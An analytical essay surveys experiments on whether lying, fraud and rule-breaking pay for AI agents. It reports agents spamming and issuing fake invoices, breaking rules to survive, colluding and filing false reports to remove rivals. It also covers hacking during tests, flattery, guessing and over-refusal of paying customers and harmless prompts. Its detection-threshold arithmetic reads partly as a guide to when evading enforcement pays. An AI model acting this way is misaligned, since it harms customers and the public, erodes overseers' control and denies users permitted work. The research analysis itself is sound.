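Agents have also run real shops, where customers can do things that the designers of a simulation did not plan for. In Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. The shop lost money because the agent was easy to persuade and careless about costs, and a willingness to lie would not have fixed either problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven agent-run vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies or firms close to the industry. Staff there may enjoy testing an agent's limits more than most shoppers do.

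Agents with fewer restrictions have not done better. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. It lied and spammed, gained five users, earned nothing and lost $447. The same model told no known lies to suppliers in Andon Labs' tests, so a good record in one setting doesn't guarantee good behavior in another.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and a computer each, and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and bombarded them with emails until one user complained publicly. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Together the agents sent 2,797 spam emails and spent nearly $3,200,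 mostly on computing, but made no money.

The agents made no sales from 2,797 spam emails, so the true rate was probably below one sale in 900, at least for the products they had to offer. The invoices are much weaker evidence, because Bottleneck Labs voided them immediately, before anyone could pay. If strangers had paid even 2 percent of the $12,431 billed, the fraud would have brought in about $250 at almost no cost.

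Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, ran a tidier version of this experiment. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. Under the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents could not contact strangers to sell things, and they had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money.

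| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, refused to accept websites' terms of service for its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times. According to Faisal, it also interpreted the 24-hour delivery deadline so strictly that it rejected people who were ready to pay, including a Santa actor who was available within that time.

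Those refusals may have lost Astra some sales, but they probably didn't keep it from making a profit. Its businesses lost $447 together, and the average sale across all 15 businesses brought in about $69, so they would have needed six or seven more sales, with no extra expenses, to break even. Astra also misunderstood what the rule required when it turned away the customers, so this was over-refusal. Its refusal to accept the terms of service is harder to classify. Accepting a contract on a company's behalf without authority could be a legal problem, but nearly every online business has to accept some terms of service, and a person could have authorised the agent in advance.

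The other two models differed on a smaller matter. Fable 5.2 would not enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, while Neon made one up twice. Neon also promised customers things it didn't yet have. Having fewer constraints let it finish tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it made only one sale, compared with 11 for Fable 5.2. All 12 sales came through Google ads. Only 1.7 percent of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's ads bought something, against about 4 percent for a typical business run by people.

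## How enforcement changes whether breaking rules pays

If enforcement is what makes breaking rules unprofitable, then breaking them should be profitable without enforcement and become unprofitable as enforcement tightens. Vending-Bench has so little enforcement that it can test only the first prediction. Other experiments test the second by keeping the rules fixed and varying enforcement.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) was an early attempt to measure how much reward agents give up by behaving well. It put agents into 134 text adventure games. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), the agents deceived, harmed and sought power whenever this increased their reward. The games' writers had fixed the outcome of each choice in advance, so the benchmark couldn't show how stricter policing would change the agents' rewards.

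### Survival without police

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, put four copies of one model into a 13-turn simulation. Each copy loses a unit of power every turn and shuts down permanently at zero, so it needs about 12.5 units to last until the end. It can draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery, or take 10 units at once from a power grid that supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt includes a rule against using the grid and an explanation that doing so harms people, but there is no penalty for breaking the rule.

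These are some of the results when each copy started with 10 units and the battery held another 10:

| Model | Uses of the grid per run | Copies that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 92.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 100% |

The models that kept the rule did far worse. But when each copy started with 15 or 30 units, enough to last all 13 turns, every Claude copy survived too. In the harsh version, the rule-abiding models lost copies because they failed to share the battery. Each copy was 2.5 units short, so four equal shares would have saved them all without breaking the rule.

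Most of the violations also gained nothing. One use of the grid brings a copy to 20 units, more than it needs, so four uses per run would have been enough for the whole group. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36 uses. In another version, after each use of the grid, the program told the copy that it felt guilty and recorded this in its memory. Qwen 2.5 72B then used the grid 3.9 times per run instead of 31.3, and 39 of its 40 copies still survived.

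Mohammadi and Yavari never varied the policing, but we can use their numbers to roughly estimate how much would be needed. If a copy caught using the grid is switched off, and a copy that keeps the rule has a 45 percent chance of surviving, then using the grid once improves a copy's chances unless the risk of getting caught is above 55 percent. A copy that uses it nine times, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's copies did on average, does worse than an obedient one once the risk per use passes about 8.5 percent. For a copy that starts with 15 units, any risk makes the grid a bad choice. Light policing would therefore be enough to make greedy use of the grid a bad choice, but it wouldn't stop a desperate agent from breaking the rule once.

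The models in this comparison may also differ in how well they plan, and copies of different models never competed against each other.

### Fines that change the decision

Okamoto and colleagues kept the rule the same and varied the fine. Their agent buys toner for a company, and a regulation requires large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charges $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saves $2,400.

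When the prompt stated the rule as a command and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models obeyed every time. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. That fine was too small to deter anyone, because even if it were certain, it would only cancel the saving from breaking the rule. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent, and Gemma 4's fell from 100 to 48 percent. When the researchers made an audit likely and raised the fine to $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash went back to obeying every time. At that fine, breaking the rule would have saved money on average only if the chance of being fined was below one third.

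When the fine wasn't mentioned, Gemini 3 Flash followed the rule even though this meant giving up $2,400 an order. Once the weak enforcement was mentioned, it acted like an offender in Becker's model, who breaks a rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected punishment. Five models still followed the rule in every trial with the small fine. Compliance fell less in some others, and those declines could be chance because each combination of model and condition had at most 25 trials.

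Factors other than the stated odds also affected compliance. In a version that described the regulation but gave no commands, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8 percent of the time under the small fine, and 92 percent of the time after it was told that another company had been fined. By contrast, when an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance under the small fine fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. The fines existed only in the prompt, so the experiment measures what agents do when they read about enforcement, not what they would learn from paying a fine.

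Agents can also lose money to a penalty without connecting it to what they did. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a marketplace where AI merchants write product listings and often invent features. Customer complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales. This penalty alone barely changed how much the merchants invented. The researchers then added a short note telling merchants whose rating had fallen to reconsider whatever might have caused the loss. With the penalty, the note and a memory of it, the share of added claims that were false fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had invented the most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two.

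The note didn't mention honesty, and only merchants whose ratings fell saw it. It seems these models would stop lying when it hurt their sales, but only once something prompted them to look for the cause. Until then, a penalty makes lying less profitable but no less common. The penalty can still favour honest merchants if operators replace the agents that sell least.

### Sanctions against cartels

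Price-fixing is a good test of enforcement because the agents benefit from it jointly and a regulator can look for signs of it in the market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms run by AI agents repeatedly choose how much of two goods to produce. The firms could avoid competing if each stuck to a different good. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three regimes.

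| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | $79,829 |
| Written ban in the prompt | 44.4% | $76,711 |
| Monitoring, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | $66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. Under the third regime, a program checked output and market share for suspicious patterns. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend the firm from the market.

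If dividing the market raised a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,200 a round, a 35 percent fine would take $420, so collusion would pay unless the firm was fined in more than about 48 percent of rounds. With a 100 percent fine, the threshold would be about 17 percent. The experiment's monitoring was intensive, with some warning or sanction in 81 of the 90 runs. The first usually took effect around the fifth round, which is faster than regulators act in most real markets.

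Total profit was 16 percent lower with enforcement than with no rule. That drop includes fines on firms that colluded, so it doesn't measure the cost of obeying a rule against collusion. An agent that refused to collude in this market would have avoided those fines, and refusing would have cost it much less than in the market without a regulator.

An overseer's threat deters an AI agent less when the agent's employer makes a bigger threat. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which five AI sellers traded metal with five AI buyers and the competitive price was $90. Sellers who could message one another traded at an average of $90.52. When an overseer read their messages and threatened to revoke their licences, the average fell to $86.24. When the sellers also received a message from the chief executive threatening to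 decommission those with poor margins, the average rose to $96.16, almost the same as with the executive's threat alone.

The higher prices didn't clearly make the sellers richer. Without any threats, sellers who could send messages earned an average total of $451, compared with $613 for those who couldn't, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Sellers who hold out for a high price lose sales. So a rule against collusive messages might have cost the sellers in this market nothing, even with no regulator.

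### When rule-breakers use the police

Those regulators were programs that the agents could not use against each other. Real platforms often rely on users to report violations, so an unscrupulous agent can report its rivals.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, a contest between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and the penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing. Half the agents in each population were bad. Some bad agents ran on a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on harmful advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others had a prompt telling them to win at all costs, with "NO ethical considerations". The main experiments used versions of Qwen3-Next-80B and ran for 15 rounds.

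At first, any report led to the reported agent's immediate removal. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports, and agents that had broken no rule were removed nearly as fast as violators. Some of the bad agents wrote in their reasoning that reporting was a way to eliminate competition. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because other agents' overfishing reduced their own catch.

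Ye and Steinhardt then had a small model check each report. In their most reliable design, the platform also scored each agent's reliability and gave less weight to reports from agents with low scores. Each false report carried a heavier penalty than the one before, so an agent couldn't keep its score up by mixing true reports with false ones. With a penalty factor of 3, for example, a new agent's score falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two.

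The table shows the results for agents told to ignore ethics. A score of 2 roughly means that violators were removed at twice the rate of agents that had broken no rule. A score of 1 is no better than chance.

| Simulation and instructions | Every report believed | Reports checked | Checked and weighted by reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, ignore ethics | 1.97 | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| Chatbots, ignore ethics | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.93 |
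| Fishing, ignore ethics | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.91 |
| Marketing, also use reports to remove rivals | 0.91 | 1.34 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, also use reports to remove rivals | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, also use reports to remove rivals | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.23 |

Agents with no ethics were usually removed more often than the others where the platform checked reports, and in many cases less often where it didn't. These figures count only removals, and an agent that earns more per round can end up with a higher total despite a greater risk of removal. If violators face a 10 percent risk of removal each round, they last an average of 7.9 of the 15 rounds. If honest agents are never removed, a violator has to earn 89 percent more per round to match an honest agent's total. If false reports give honest agents a 5 percent risk of removal each round, they last 10.7 rounds on average, and the violator needs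 to earn only 35 percent more.

Peer punishment can fail even without scheming. In simulations from *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players contributed to a common pool and could then punish one another. Adding punishment slightly lowered contributions. Models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish players who gave more, while a 32-billion-parameter model punished those who gave less.

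### How much policing agents meet now

In the experiments, researchers set or at least influence the chance of detection. Outside the experiments, that chance is largely unknown, but several incidents in 2026 give some indication of it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had done something similar (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

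In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) and Fortune's coverage that October, detecting and reporting the incident took two months, a delay the police called unacceptable.

These cases can't give a detection rate, but the two-month delay shows how long an agent might go undetected. In the earlier example, fraud brought in $4 an hour more than honest work and getting caught cost $500. An agent that ran continuously for two months before being caught would make $5,760 more than an honest one and lose $500. That is one detection in about 1,440 hours, or 0.07 percent an hour, less than a tenth of the 0.8 percent an hour needed to make fraud unprofitable.

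A single case is weak evidence, and nobody lost money to the false tip. A bank or a robbed customer would probably notice sooner. But a large developer testing its own model can read everything the model did, which most victims and regulators cannot do. An agent working for a small, careless operator may well face weaker enforcement than the one in this case.

These agents were also pursuing tasks in tests rather than trying to make money, so the incidents provide evidence about detection but little about whether break-ins are profitable.

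### Penalties that fall on developers

Within months, the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts the tests outside the law.

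All these measures target companies. An agent has no money of its own to pay a fine, so what it loses depends on what its developer does next. If the developer retrains or withdraws the model, every copy is affected, which is a much stronger form of selection than removing one offender. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could change how the company designs its models. But its first response to the incidents on real websites was to suspend live internet access in all its internal evaluations. That makes further incidents less likely, but it doesn't favour well-behaved models, because they lose access too.

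The size of the fine partly determines how hard a developer works to remove the behaviour. If a model's willingness to cut corners added profit worth 1 percent of a large company's turnover, the maximum fine would outweigh that gain on average only if the yearly chance of paying it were above one third. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million fine is 30 times a 1 percent gain, so a 3.3 percent chance would be enough, provided the company could pay. Lawsuits, lost customers and exclusion from the European market would lower both thresholds. A developer can also reduce its expected fines by making violations harder to find, which would select for agents that hide what they do.

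Enforcement may penalize someone other than the person who profits from breaking a rule. If a customer uses an agent for fraud and keeps the proceeds while regulators pursue the developer, the developer has a reason to add constraints, but the customer has a reason to look for a model without them.

Some sanctions can reach the agent more directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists several, including lower scores for agents that are still learning, loss of tools or communication channels, and exclusion from a network. A marketplace could remove an agent's tools or channels, or exclude it, without waiting for the developer or a court. This would make rule-breaking less profitable for the agent, as long as its operator couldn't restart it under a new account.

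## Truthfulness in the competition for customers, votes and attention

Most of the untruths that could help an AI product never reach a regulator. Nobody fines a company because its chatbot told a user he was right to shout at his sister, and few agencies would pursue a seller for calling a plastic phone case "premium". The competitive value of such statements depends on whether the people who hear them then buy, vote, click or come back.

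### Models trained to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience and measured whether the models became less truthful. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The prompts included an instruction to stay faithful to the source material.

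GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each character, it read two messages about the same product, candidate or article, wrote down the character's thoughts and picked the one the character preferred. In the simpler training method, the model being trained learned to imitate the message most characters preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the characters' thoughts.

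GPT-4o then checked the sales pitches for unfair or deceptive practices, using the terms of American consumer law. It counted a speech or post as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source. This test is crude, since it would flag a correct figure recalled from memory and miss a lie that contained no numbers. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Another changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

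El and Zou's headline figures are a 6.3 percent rise in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent rise in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. The gains in sales, vote share and engagement are percentage points above an even split when a trained model competes against its untrained original. For sales and elections, the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The table pairs figures from the same run.

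| Task and model | Training | Wins against the original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | Choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Llama | Choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | Choices only | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Elections, Llama | Choices and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | Choices and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
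| Social media, Llama | Choices and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

These pairs show that deception usually rose along with success, but not how much honesty would lower a model's win rate. To measure that, El and Zou would have had to train another model equally hard while discarding every deceptive message, then compare the two models' win rates.

The absolute rates put a rough limit on how much of the gain could have come from lies. If every deceptive sales pitch (2.60 percent of the total) won its contest and an honest version would have lost, deception would account for 2.6 points of the 5.9-point gain, or less than half. In a hand check of 20 pitches, GPT-4o missed two of the ten that a person considered misleading. If it missed a fifth of all misleading pitches, the limit rises to about 3.3 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the limit is 4.8 of 7.5 points. The real effects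 are probably well below these limits, since an honest version would sometimes have won too.

Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell by 29 percent. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar traits, election disinformation didn't rise on average, although the trained models still won more votes. Deceptive sales pitches and populist language increased with both audiences.

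The simulated shoppers never received a product, so they could not check whether the case was silicone, ask for a refund or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 56 percent of 925 choices. So the gain carries over to human readers, but they also had no way to check a claim or punish a seller.

### What an honest persuader gives up

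An experiment on conspiracy theories gives a closer estimate of the competitive disadvantage of honesty. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked to a chatbot about a theory they were unsure of. The chatbot argued either for or against it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

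Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, about 60 percent less than before. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, and the difference from 12.9 could easily be due to chance. About 91 percent of the theories were false, so requiring accuracy made the chatbot much less persuasive when the facts were against it and little or no less persuasive when they were on its side.

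Some of the loss came from the chatbot not promoting the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often arguing against it instead. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of its earlier effect, partly by arranging true facts to suggest a false conclusion. A rule against false statements therefore reduces a chatbot's persuasiveness less than a rule against misleading people would.

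Selling is different from promoting conspiracies, but if the same pattern holds, honesty would do little harm to the maker of a good product but would ruin the maker of a worthless one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a system that writes property listings using only verifiable facts. People rated its listings as more persuasive than those written by professional estate agents or ordinary language models. The comparison didn't include a version of the system that was allowed to lie.

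Honesty may also limit how much a persuader can say. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models. The most persuasive models filled their replies with factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

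The false claims seem to have been a by-product that didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became no more persuasive. The increase was small, so this test is weak, but across all the conditions, false claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) similarly reports that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

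This suggests a way to estimate how much persuasiveness a model would lose by dropping false claims. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion. Dropping the inaccurate claims would therefore reduce the 15.9-point persuasive effect by about 2 points, or less if the model replaced them with true ones. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure is a correlation.

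### Flattery

A chatbot can attract repeat visits by leaving users' opinions unchallenged. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed people's actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time.

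The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the experiments that compared trust, they trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. In the live chat, that 13 percent was a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, so it doesn't mean 13 percent more users would return.

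In the study's live experiment, the chatbot that did not flatter users had instructions to treat their actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper. The experiment therefore compares automatic approval with automatic disapproval. An honest adviser would sometimes tell users that they were right, so the competitive disadvantage of honesty is probably smaller than the gap between the two chatbots.

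Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". People have no reason to penalise flattery they don't notice. They may object loudly when they do notice it, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a public backlash against its flattery. But Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from before that update. Its milder flattery still affected users' judgment, and it had not provoked the same outcry.

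### Admitting ignorance

A model can also mislead by answering a question when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all those it fails to answer correctly.

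Highly ranked models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis put the rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In November it gave 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it ranked second among all models on its overall index. A low rate isn't enough to make a model useful, though. The company once found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B.

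The test's main score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and has no penalty for declining. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Opus 5.5 scored 48. Together with the hallucination rates, these scores imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

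(Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. A buyer should prefer Carbon on this test if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers surely do that much harm to a lawyer looking up precedents, but perhaps not to someone doing a crossword. But a buyer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones sees only that Opus answered 83 questions and Carbon answered 63.

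Some indirect evidence suggests that buyers care whether a model guesses. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its overall index in version 4.0, so guessing now lowers a model's ranking. OpenAI listed a hallucination rate in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company changed the figure from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours. OpenAI probably wouldn't have advertised the rate if it thought customers ignored it. But the overall index also rewards other abilities, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second despite guessing so often. Neither the index nor the announcement shows that a model lost customers because it guessed, or gained any by admitting ignorance.

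### When customers come back

Repeat business can make a lie unprofitable. Suppose an honest pitch wins 50 out of every 100 shoppers, and adding a false claim wins 56. Each sale earns $10, and a satisfied customer buys four more times. The honest seller makes $2,500, and the dishonest one makes $2,800 if nobody finds out. But if customers who discover the lie never return, the dishonest seller earns less than the honest one once more than 13 percent of its customers discover it.

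| Later purchases by a satisfied customer | Discovery rate above which lying loses money, if the lie wins 6 extra shoppers | The same, if it wins 1 extra shopper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never |
| 1 | 21% | 4% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.5% |

The six extra shoppers reflect the whole gain in El and Zou's sales experiment. Much of that gain came from better writing, so the last column may be more accurate for an ordinary exaggeration. Customers can see whether a watch case is silicone when they open the parcel, so lying about the material, unlike the vending agents' bluffs about rival prices, would probably lose money for any seller who wants repeat orders.

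Buyers who already know something about the subject are harder to fool. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) estimates that arguing for the truth gives a persuader an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who are 90 percent confident in their initial answer, but only about 1 point with people who are 50 percent confident. A rival can also give buyers the knowledge they lack. When Costello and colleagues had a chatbot correct the false claims participants had just heard, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its original level. People were also more willing to share what they had learned from the debunking chatbot than from the one promoting conspiracy theories, which suggests that honest sellers may gain more from word of mouth.

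Reputation alone may not keep AI sellers honest. In the simulated online market of *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), AI sellers kept deceiving buyers even when they had a reputation to protect. When sellers could also back their claims with a warrant, deception nearly disappeared under two kinds of financial pressure, and sellers earned more. In a price war, however, deception returned to about the level found with reputation alone, even with warrants, because thin margins had reduced the advantage of honest selling.

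Voters can punish a lie at the next election, but that is often years after the winner took office. Someone who likes a false post may never see its author again. The need for repeat business is even less likely to correct a chatbot's flattery, because the user may never discover that the advice was bad. Someone who believes a chatbot when it says he owes his sister no apology may blame her when they stop speaking, and go back to the chatbot to talk about it.

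## What refusals cost in capability and usefulness

Customers notice a refusal more easily than a lie, because the work doesn't get done. A developer that trains a model to refuse harmful work loses whatever people would have paid for that work. The training may also make the model worse at unrelated tasks and cause it to refuse harmless requests by mistake.

### Ability lost in training

Safety training can do a lot of damage to a model's capabilities if the examples are badly chosen. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They used two sets of examples. In one, the same short piece of reasoning preceded every refusal, while in the other the reasoning was long and varied. They then tested the model on competition mathematics (AIME24 and MATH500) and graduate-level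 science (GPQA).

| Version of s1.1-32B | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful questions answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After, short reasoning | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After, long reasoning | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Ten minutes of training on the short examples halved the model's average score. That put it below the 40.8 percent scored by the ordinary chat model it was built on, probably because the thousand training examples contained almost no reasoning.

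Models that lost more ability didn't always gain more safety. LIMO, another reasoning model, lost 8 points on GPQA after training on the long examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, and its rate fell from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. Huang and colleagues suspect the DeepSeek model lost less because the examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own reasoning.

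They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable, but later methods have nearly removed it on tests of this kind. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, trained models on safety and ordinary reasoning problems together and corrected each training step that would have made reasoning worse. If *g*_s is the safety gradient (the direction of change that the safety examples call for) and *g*_r is the reasoning gradient, the method replaces *g*_s with

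*g̃*_s = *g*_s − [min(0, *g*_s · *g*_r) / ‖*g*_r‖²] *g*_r.

The formula removes the conflicting part of the safety step only when the two directions conflict. For example, if *g*_r is (1, 0) and *g*_s is (−3, 4), the corrected safety step is (0, 4). This protects reasoning only approximately, because the gradients change over the length of a real step.

The table gives average scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

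| Size of model | Before safety training | After SAVeR2 | After five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9% | 47.4% | 43.5–46.0% |
| 7 billion | 65.5% | 64.8% | 60.0–63.5% |
| 14 billion | 73.4% | 73.8% | 64.4–72.6% |

Some individual scores still fell. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 percent on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, went from 86.6 to 85.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A developer could make up a one-point loss elsewhere, but a nine-point loss, the worst in the table, could drive customers away.

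### Whether removing refusals makes a model better

If safety training can lower a model's ability, removing its refusals might bring some of that ability back. A clean way to check would be to remove one model's refusals, change nothing else, and repeat the same mathematics and coding tests. Two comparisons only approximate this.

The training that gave s1.1-32B its reasoning skill also accidentally weakened the refusals of the chat model it was built on. Harmful answers rose from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, while the average test score rose from 40.8 to 63.4. The practice at reasoning explains the higher score well enough without the lost refusals.

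The other comparison is between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different filters. Fable's filters route risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Mythos has some of those filters lifted. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's finding that more than 95 percent of Fable sessions never trigger this rerouting, and that in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. So lifting the filters doesn't improve ordinary work. But Mythos keeps its trained refusals, so the comparison can't show what removing those would do.

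There is little reason to expect that removing a model's refusals will make it better at tasks it already accepts. If the safety training was done well, the model lost hardly any ability that could be recovered. Poor training may have taught it to stop reasoning early, which removing refusals may not fix. The removal process can also damage the model. Any gain would have to come from tasks the model used to refuse.

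### Harmless requests refused by mistake

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks "How to kill a python process". The user wants to stop a program written in Python, but a model that reacts to the words may refuse.

Models from 2023 and 2024 often refused legitimate requests. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Llama 2 13B refused 74 percent of prompts in a task about judging offensiveness when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. Llama 3 8B refused 55 percent and Gemma 2 9B refused 40 percent. False refusals were less of a problem when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

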